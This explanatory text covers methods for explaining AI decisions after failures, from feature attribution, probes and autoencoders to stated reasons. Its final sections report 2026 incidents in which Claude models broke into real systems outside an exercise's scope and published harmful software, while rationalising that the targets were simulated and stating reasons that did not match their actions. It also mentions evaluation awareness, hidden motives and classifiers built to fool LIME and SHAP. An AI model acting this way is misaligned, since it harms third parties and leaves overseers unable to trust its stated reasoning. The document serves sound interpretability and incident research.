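Suppose half of the navy's recordings show missiles over the sea and half show aircraft over the coast. Network B outputs 1 for the sea and 0 for the coast, regardless of the object, so its average output is 1/2. It then misclassifies a friendly jet over the sea as a missile. If the method treats the inputs as independent, it correctly scores the background 1/2 and the jet's shape 0. Under the original definition, the background scores 3/4 and the shape scores −1/4. The recordings contain aircraft only over the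 coast, so knowing that the object is an aircraft lowers the expected output. The shape therefore seems to have made the mistake less likely, although the network does not use it.

### Integrated gradients, LIME and heat maps

A simpler score is the gradient, how fast the output changes as one input rises slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though this input is the only reason the output is not 0.

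Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

Here *f* is the network's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores again add up to the difference in output. The method typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while exact Shapley values for thousands of pixels are impractical to compute.

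The two methods can give different answers even when both calculations are exact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

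"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline for photographs. On radar images, this baseline could hide evidence. The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. In a synthetic aperture radar image, the shadow behind an object is nearly black, but its outline is informative. Shaya cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which the shadow alone was enough to identify military vehicles 77% of the time. An investigator who used a black baseline might wrongly conclude that the shadow had played almost no part in the decision.

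LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near the original input. The weights in that sum are the scores. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches and replaces some of them with the average of neighbouring pixels. The scores depend on the patch size, the replacement, and how "near" is defined.

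Grad-CAM produces a heat map over an image. Many image networks compute a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a label, such as "missile", depends on each feature map, then adds the maps together, weighted by these results. It keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the original image. Because the grids are coarse, the bright regions are blurred and may spill over the edge of an object.

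### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer from such scores about a network's behaviour near the original input. Would the output have fallen if the aircraft had been slightly slower? Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the average output on the baseline.
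- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP, in the version that most software uses, and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns an investigator who must choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with speed near this point" and "it falls". Let the sensitivity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and the specificity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the model on which the investigator does worst. If the investigator sees only the scores from a complete and linear method, then for rich enough classes of model,

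specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so a person can reach this limit without looking at the model.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. Suppose a track flies at 300 metres per second and the baseline is a track at 100. Completeness then forces the score for speed to equal the output at 300 minus the output at 100. Here are three invented networks:

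| Network | Output at 290 | Output at 300 | Output at 310 | Output at 100 | Score for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first two models give speed the same score, but slowing the aircraft slightly lowers the output of one and raises the output of the other. The first and third behave identically near the actual speed, yet speed scores 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. The general proof similarly constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score, by adjusting the output at points away from the input that the baseline covers. Linearity extends this construction to many inputs.

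The class of models must be rich enough to contain these constructions, and ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. This worst-case result shows that the scores alone guarantee nothing about a network's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether they are usually informative for networks trained on real data.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes, but every method was close to chance on the images.

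The theorem has several limits:

- It does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer.
- It does not apply to gradients or LIME, which lack the two properties. A gradient is reliable for small enough changes, though it can fail for larger ones.
- It does not apply to SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.
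- It assumes inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. The yes-or-no conditions D, N and J fall outside it, so the two systems with equal Shapley values are a separate illustration of the same weakness.

The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores, but later papers have sometimes misstated it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), for example, describe it in *The Attribution Impossibility* as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

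The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the output changes by at least *ε* when one input rises by up to *δ*, and knows that the output never changes faster than *L* times the input. The investigator tries *n* random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

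1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. This is still practical for a single network, since the test would take 20 seconds if each query took a millisecond. The hard part in practice may be determining *L*, which nobody knows exactly for a large network.

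This remedy is a form of replay, applied to the learned component alone instead of the whole system.

### Earlier tests and criticisms

Doubts about attribution predate the theorem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for methods that highlight parts of an image. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

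Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed when the weights were random. The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

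When the network's weights were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed completely, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the resulting map. The formula multiplies by the input, so the object's shape remains visible whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the weight test depended on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. A map that passes these tests depends on the network but may still be inaccurate.

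Different methods also disagree, which is a more practical problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. After a misfire, a manufacturer and a victim's lawyer could therefore each present a respectable method that supports their side.

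*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train networks so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the network, so it can't help with a system that has already fired.

Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a limit on ranking inputs by their overall importance to a model. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good networks may rely on either, so a ranking must either change when engineers retrain the model or be wrong about some of the networks. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

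Averaging over 25 networks suits someone who studies the data, but an investigator must explain one particular network, which an average over 25 others may not describe. Instability across retraining is therefore less of a problem after a misfire than it first appears, if the investigator has the exact weights.

A more worrying problem is that someone can deliberately build a model to deceive these methods. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this difference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) to build classifiers that decided entirely by race or sex on real cases, while the explanations pointed to harmless features. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to make the two methods harder to fool.

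A manufacturer that wanted to hide a known fault could in principle do the same. Even if nobody has tampered with the network, the scores may partly reflect how much the artificial inputs differ from the training data.

### Heat maps of radar images

Heat maps of radar images can be hard to interpret. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 network on satellite radar images of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft, with 800 images of each. They compared six kinds of heat map on 14 images. The bright regions in the Grad-CAM maps were too spread out, and in some images they fell on the background instead of the ship or aircraft.

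Sun and colleagues think this is probably a fault of the map, which its inventors designed for ordinary photographs. But the map may be accurate, and the network may be using the background as a shortcut. Ships lie in water and satellite images mostly show aircraft parked on airfields, so the background could help a network tell them apart. Sun and colleagues report no test that would distinguish these explanations.

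There is good evidence that neural networks that classify radar images can rely on the background. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that recognised military vehicles with 97.6% accuracy, and found that it relied on the surroundings for six of the ten vehicle types. Other researchers used Shapley values to measure the contributions of vehicle, shadow and background, and traced the problem to how strongly each type of vehicle stood out from its surroundings in the data. In one experiment, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when researchers swapped the backgrounds of the test images.

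Sun and colleagues' alternative produces neater maps that cover almost the whole target, but it multiplies the feature maps by the radar image. Ships and aircraft are usually bright in radar images and water is dark, so this step pushes the map towards the target whether or not the network used the target. Multiplying by the input also made integrated gradients look plausible on random networks. Judging a map by how well it covers the target assumes that the network uses the target, which is what an investigator needs to find out.

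One way to test an attribution map is to train a network to rely on a known shortcut and check whether the map highlights it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to label any picture with a white square in the corner as a car. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on the square 100% of the time for Grad-CAM and 96% of the time for a plain gradient map. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM still highlighted the empty corner 92% of the time, and the gradient map did so 56% of the time.

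The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the network is still sensitive to that corner. This is useful to an engineer studying the network's general behaviour, but it could mislead an investigator who is looking at one picture and sees a bright patch where there is nothing. Unlike investigators, the experiment's designers also knew where to look.

If the heat map for a misfire highlights the sea, investigators can check it by replaying the event with land instead. If the label changes, the map correctly highlighted the sea. If several realistic replacements make no difference, the map was probably wrong.

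### Explaining a learned policy

So far, the learned component has been a classifier, but other learned components choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and develops a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is often a neural network.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained such a policy to protect three sites from 50 attacking drones. The policy assigns a target to each of four effectors, which are guns or beam weapons, every tenth of a second. Its inputs are noisy estimates of each drone's position, size and explosive power, and the state of the effectors. The penalty for a hit is the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the site. Over hundreds of simulated attacks, the learned policy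 allowed less damage on average than a policy with written rules.

If a drone gets through, an investigator has to decide which output to explain before computing any attribution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the policy as a whole.

An investigator can explain a single action, such as the second gun aiming at drone 17, by scoring the inputs behind it. Often it is more useful to explain why the gun aimed at drone 17 rather than drone 23, by scoring how much each input contributed to the difference between the outputs for the two drones. A feature such as the gun's readiness may raise both outputs equally, in which case it doesn't help explain the choice.

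Palmas's network also estimates how much damage is still to come. Attributions for this value estimate might show that a cluster of drones near the most valuable site raised it. They would not show why the gun aimed at drone 17, because the network chooses targets through a separate output and uses the value estimate only during training. In other designs, such as Q-learning, the program estimates a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value, so the estimates determine the choice. An investigator has to know which design the system uses before using a value estimate to explain a decision.

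The cause may also lie in an earlier decision. In Palmas's simulation, an effector needs a second to turn 90 degrees, during which the policy makes ten decisions, and half a second to recharge after firing. A drone might get through because the policy had sent the nearest effector after another target a second earlier. The last decision might then be the best one available, and even a perfect attribution of it would not reveal a mistake. To find the mistake, the investigator would have to change earlier decisions one at a time and let the simulation continue from each. Palmas has published the code and the simulator, so this is possible.

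Attributions for single actions also have technical problems. Palmas's network receives each drone's recent positions as well as its current one, so that it can infer motion. These positions are strongly correlated, so a method that varies them separately will create impossible tracks in which drones jump across the sky. The resulting scores partly reflect how the network handles such tracks.

Explaining the whole policy usually means training a simpler model to imitate it. Saulières counts 34 papers that do this, half of them with decision trees, which people can read as a list of conditions. Such a tree closely resembles the written criteria that the RAF board could examine after the Tornado shootdown. But it may match the policy in nearly every situation and differ in the rare one that led to the misfire, so the investigator has to check that the tree makes the same mistake on the recorded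 inputs.

Palmas cites work by Çetin and colleagues (2024) that applied SHAP to programs trained to counter drones. In network defence, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) observe in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most explanation tools "explain static predictions" rather than decisions that develop over time. After a misfire, investigators most need counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have had to be different for the system to act differently, but Saulières notes that these are under-represented in research on learned policies.

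### Scores as hypotheses

Attribution is most useful for deciding what to test. When a scene has too many elements to replay every combination, scores can suggest which to try first. Elimelech and colleagues used their responsibility scores for simulated car crashes this way, and accepted an explanation only after a rerun reproduced the crash.

Scores can also point investigators to factors they hadn't thought of varying. In the friendly aircraft example, a heat map of the raw radar data might have shown a bright patch caused by the jamming, leading investigators who had overlooked the jamming to add it to the list. The map need not be very reliable for this purpose, because a false lead means only a few extra runs.

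Low scores need more care, because an investigator who trusts one may dismiss an element without testing it. When the baseline includes jamming, the missing IFF reply and the jamming both score zero, yet removing both together would have saved the aircraft.

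## Internal activations and the system's stated reasons

A replay can show that a network labeled an aircraft as a missile because of the sea in the background, but not how the sea affected the network's computation. Investigators have to examine the network's activations to learn that. If the component is a language model, they can also read its stated reasons, meaning the text it writes about why it acts, either while acting or in reply to later questions.

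Activations are part of the computation that produced the decision, but they are long lists of numbers that someone has to interpret. The network's stated reasons are easier to read because they are in plain language, but they are another output and may not describe how the network reached the decision.

### A language model that assigns interceptors

Stated reasons matter for missile defence mainly because researchers are trying out language models as well as classifiers. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) proposes a language model for deciding which interceptor should pursue which target. The system, developed at the German Aerospace Center, exists only in simulation.

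At each decision step, a program writes a prompt for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt lists the distance and closing speed between every interceptor and every target, the time until each target reaches the site it threatens, the threat levels, the priority of each site and the previous assignment. The model returns a list of target numbers, one for each interceptor, and ordinary guidance software steers the interceptors. Each query takes one to two seconds. If the answer is malformed, the program repeats the query, and after repeated errors it switches to a conventional algorithm.

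In the test, ten interceptors defending three sites stopped all ten targets, which took no evasive action. Conventional algorithms did about as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann claim "improved interpretability" as one advantage of the language model.

Their own example gives some reason for doubt. They instruct the model to return only the list, but the sample answer adds a sentence saying that the model reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most serious threat. The list is identical to the previous assignment, with interceptor 4 still on target 10 and interceptor 8 still on target 5. The researchers present this as a potential response, and the error may only be a slip in an illustration. It still shows that a stated reason can be clear, relevant and false, and that an investigator could catch the error by comparing the reason with the log.

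A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before, so a stated reason could have influenced the list only if it was written before the list. The program also changes target numbers that are out of range, so with ten targets a "12" would become a "10". Investigators would therefore need the model's raw answer as well as the assignment that the interceptors followed.

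### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on another network's activations. Suppose investigators want to know whether a radar network registered jamming. They run the network on recordings with and without jamming, save the activations *h* from one layer, and train a list of weights *v* and a constant *c* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*h* + *c*))

is close to 1 when there is jamming and close to 0 when there is none. Here *v*·*h* means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With *v* = (3, −2), *c* = −0.5 and activations of (0.8, 0.1), the sum is 2.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, and *p* is about 0.85.

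Investigators test a probe on recordings they did not use to train it. A good score shows that the layer contains information about jamming, but not that the network used it, because networks can carry information that has no effect on the output.

A probe can also learn a shortcut. A probe for "missile shape" trained on the navy's recordings, in which only missiles fly over the sea, could score perfectly by detecting the sea in the background. It would then falsely detect a missile shape when a friendly jet flew over the sea. To avoid this, investigators need recordings of aircraft over the sea, which the navy lacked.

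They can test whether the network used the information by removing the part of the activations that lies along *v*, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the label changes. This is an intervention like those in a replay, but inside the network. However, the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, so the label may change simply because the network is disrupted.

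### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what investigators think to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for patterns without labels. Engineers train it to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary:

rebuilt *h* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The constant *b* is a fixed starting point, the *d*s are the patterns, usually called features, and the *a*s are their strengths, which cannot be negative. In a common design, training minimises

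|*h* − rebuilt *h*|² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …),

where the penalty *λ* pushes most strengths to zero. With *b* at zero, for example, the activations (2, 3, 2) might become 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0), which uses two features out of thousands.

Training does not name the features, so a person or another model looks at the inputs on which each feature is strongest and guesses what it stands for. If a feature is strongest on missiles over the sea, "missile" and "sea" are both plausible names. Low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary captures most of the activations, but not that the names are right. To test a name, investigators can check how strong the feature is on new inputs, or change its strength and see how the output changes.

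These dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. This is a particular concern after a misfire, because a dictionary built from ordinary recordings may have no entry for a rare scene. Both probes and sparse autoencoders apply simple linear operations to the activations. This presumably leaves them less room to add information that isn't in the activations, but they may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

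### Natural language autoencoders

The main subject of that paper, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is a method that turns activations into a paragraph of English. It uses two further copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

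|*h* − *R*(*z*)|².

The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. The measure of success is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activations. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. In early trials without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests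 that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions were often wrong in their details. They quoted phrases that did not appear in the input text, and false claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, because there is no text to compare with a claim about the model's reasoning.

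The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. In one experiment, the descriptions suggested that a model writing a couplet had already selected the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. So the description had captured, though imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

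The researchers also looked for signs that a model registers when it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate. The method suits comparisons like this, but a rate of 20% does not mean that a model "believes" it is being tested 20% of the time. In one evaluation, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own text, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in a long answer.

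In a harder test, automated investigators examined a small model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with the new tool but without the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools. This is a large improvement, but they still missed the motive in most attempts.

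### From a description to faulty training data

The most useful result for explaining errors involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to five such transcripts. Well before the model wrote a foreign word, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it would switch to and hardly mentioned any others. The descriptions also suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker.

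One of the English messages mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The references to Russian also began before that word. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

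The descriptions gave the developers a hypothesis specific enough to check by searching the training data, whereas an influence function would have started from the error and ranked training examples. The malformed data are better evidence than the descriptions because anyone with access can inspect the data. To prove that the malformed data caused the switching, the developers would still have to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stopped.

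Another of their cases is closer to a defensive system. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method that traces how sparse-autoencoder features affect an output supported this account. A language model that assigns interceptors might similarly disregard a sensor reading that conflicts with an earlier estimate, without mentioning it.

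### What carries over to a radar classifier

Probes and sparse autoencoders need only activations, so investigators could use them on a radar classifier if they had its weights and the recorded input. They might then learn which property of the sea misled network B. Suppose probes find wave texture at a strength of 0.9 and brightness at 0.6, and the rest of the network computes

missile score = 0.2 + 0.7 × texture + 0.1 × brightness = 0.89.

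In this invented case, removing the texture lowers the score to 0.26, while removing the brightness lowers it only to 0.83, so the texture was mainly responsible. Real features would be harder to separate because wave texture and brightness tend to occur together.

Natural language autoencoders would not work directly on a radar classifier, because both halves start as copies of the model under study and a radar classifier cannot produce text. Engineers could train a separate language model to describe the classifier's activations, but they would need initial descriptions, perhaps written by people looking at the radar images. The language model might then learn to describe what a person would expect to see in the image, whether or not the classifier had used it. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted trigger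 may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

A classifier produces no stated reasons for its outputs. How much investigators lose without them depends on how reliable such reasons are, and a series of accidents in 2026 provided an unusually detailed test of that reliability.

### Anthropic's first account and its revision

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Investigators had to find out why software had acted against the wrong targets, as they would after a defensive system misfired, although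 these were exercises in attack.

Anthropic had published a first account of three of the cases on 30 July, a week after it began reviewing its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relied heavily on what the models had written during the exercises. The models often described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they believed this, "arguably reasonably". It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour.

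In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

The investigators used four methods:

| Method | What they did | Main weakness |
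|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning text | Read what the model wrote before each action | A model may not write down everything that affects its decision |
| Follow-up questions | Stopped the transcript at some point and asked the model about its situation | Answers changed with the wording |
| Resampling | Restarted the model from a chosen point, often after editing the transcript, and compared its actions | Edits and simulated responses are imperfect, and earlier behaviour stays in the transcript |
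| Internal readings | Used natural language autoencoders, and a tool that compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Descriptions can be false, and single words are hard to interpret |

Resampling is a form of replay in which investigators can edit text to change the evidence. Anthropic still says it trusts the reasoning text and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable, since the reasoning text misled the company in July. Other language models graded most of the results, and people could not check every grade, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

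### Mythos 5: words and actions come apart

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote that the site looked like the real internet and that publishing there would be wrong if it was. In the same passage of reasoning, it concluded that the site was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered.

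To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the investigators first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the investigators put the question directly only to the copies. But excluding the 27% raises the 1% to only about 1.5%.

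The model's answers to follow-up questions depended on when it was asked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. By about action 250, around 15% did, and when the model published the software, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. It later rose to about 40% when the program condensed the transcript to save space. Investigators who each questioned the model at a different one of these points could have reached very different conclusions about what it "believed".

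The share of replies that acknowledged possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When a reply acknowledged some risk and the investigators asked why the model was continuing, in 56% of cases its answer instead expressed certainty that nothing was real. The model stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases.

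In the most informative experiment, the investigators returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan, added either evidence that the target was real or evidence that it was simulated, and let the model continue.

| Transcript | Text mentions that the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | About 11% | About 45% |
| Evidence of a real target added | 88% | About 45% |
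| Evidence of a simulation added | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence greatly changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change its actions. If the stated belief in a simulation had caused those actions, weakening that belief should have made them less common.

The model did respond to being told the truth. When the investigators inserted a line stating outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model may have had a high threshold for stopping, so that it continued unless it was nearly certain of causing harm, much as a missile defence with a low firing threshold shoots at tracks that are probably harmless. Its doubts could then have been real but too weak to make it stop. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the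 possibility that the stated belief was mostly a justification for continuing.

Some of the behaviour seems to have come from the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. The investigators inserted a reminder into the transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did.

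The internal readings added little. Of 234 actions whose text referred to a simulation, 44, or 19%, had descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation. Activations resembling those before words such as "probably" were slightly more common when the text called the environment simulated, at 11.6% of positions against 8.2% in a comparison set. Among 2,430 follow-up answers that denied any harm, 4% had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only have summarised the text. Anthropic treats these findings as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

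### The other three cases

An unreleased research model had seemed to behave better. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

Resampling made the stop look more like chance. When the investigators restarted the model at the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions (1 − 0.945⁴⁰). If the chances were closely linked from one stretch to the next, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Either way, the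 record of a single run was a poor guide to how the system tended to behave.

This model also read evidence selectively. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real while it was deliberating, whereas a separate copy labelled 66% of the same evidence that way. But its answers acknowledged at least some bias whenever the investigators asked. When they added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it within four turns in every run that began just after its original target had disappeared.

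For Claude Opus 4.7, the stated reasons were a better guide. The model wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The investigators tested both halves of this statement by adding different kinds of information:

| Information added to the transcript | Runs with any action against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
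| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An operator's instruction forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect if the model already accepted that it was real. Opus 4.7 had not examined its assumption that it was authorised. In follow-up answers it claimed authorisation 75% of the time, but when the investigators asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

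The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. The model never mentioned a simulation in its reasoning text, and in 87% of that text it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth.

### The search for a cause in training

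Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning. During reinforcement learning, milder forms appeared in a few per cent of attempts. For Mythos 5 the rate was 3.4% early in training and 2.0% late, so training does not seem to have steadily reinforced the habit. In about 0.025% of its attempts, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by writing that the setting was simulated. It was right about this, because those training tasks used imitation websites. Anthropic suspects that such training may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

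The strongest evidence came from changing the training. The developers had left out of the final version of Mythos 5 a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting failure and respecting limits, partly because they feared the exercises would make the model lazy. They later trained an intermediate version with a broader set of such exercises. Its average score in simulated tests fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released model, which came from the same intermediate version, scored 4.1.

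The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it found no single root cause. The experiment shows that different training would have made biased reasoning less common in tests, but it doesn't show that this would have prevented the incident.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of the events. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only in runs where their text described the environment as simulated, which it was, so it is hard to predict how they would behave against real systems.

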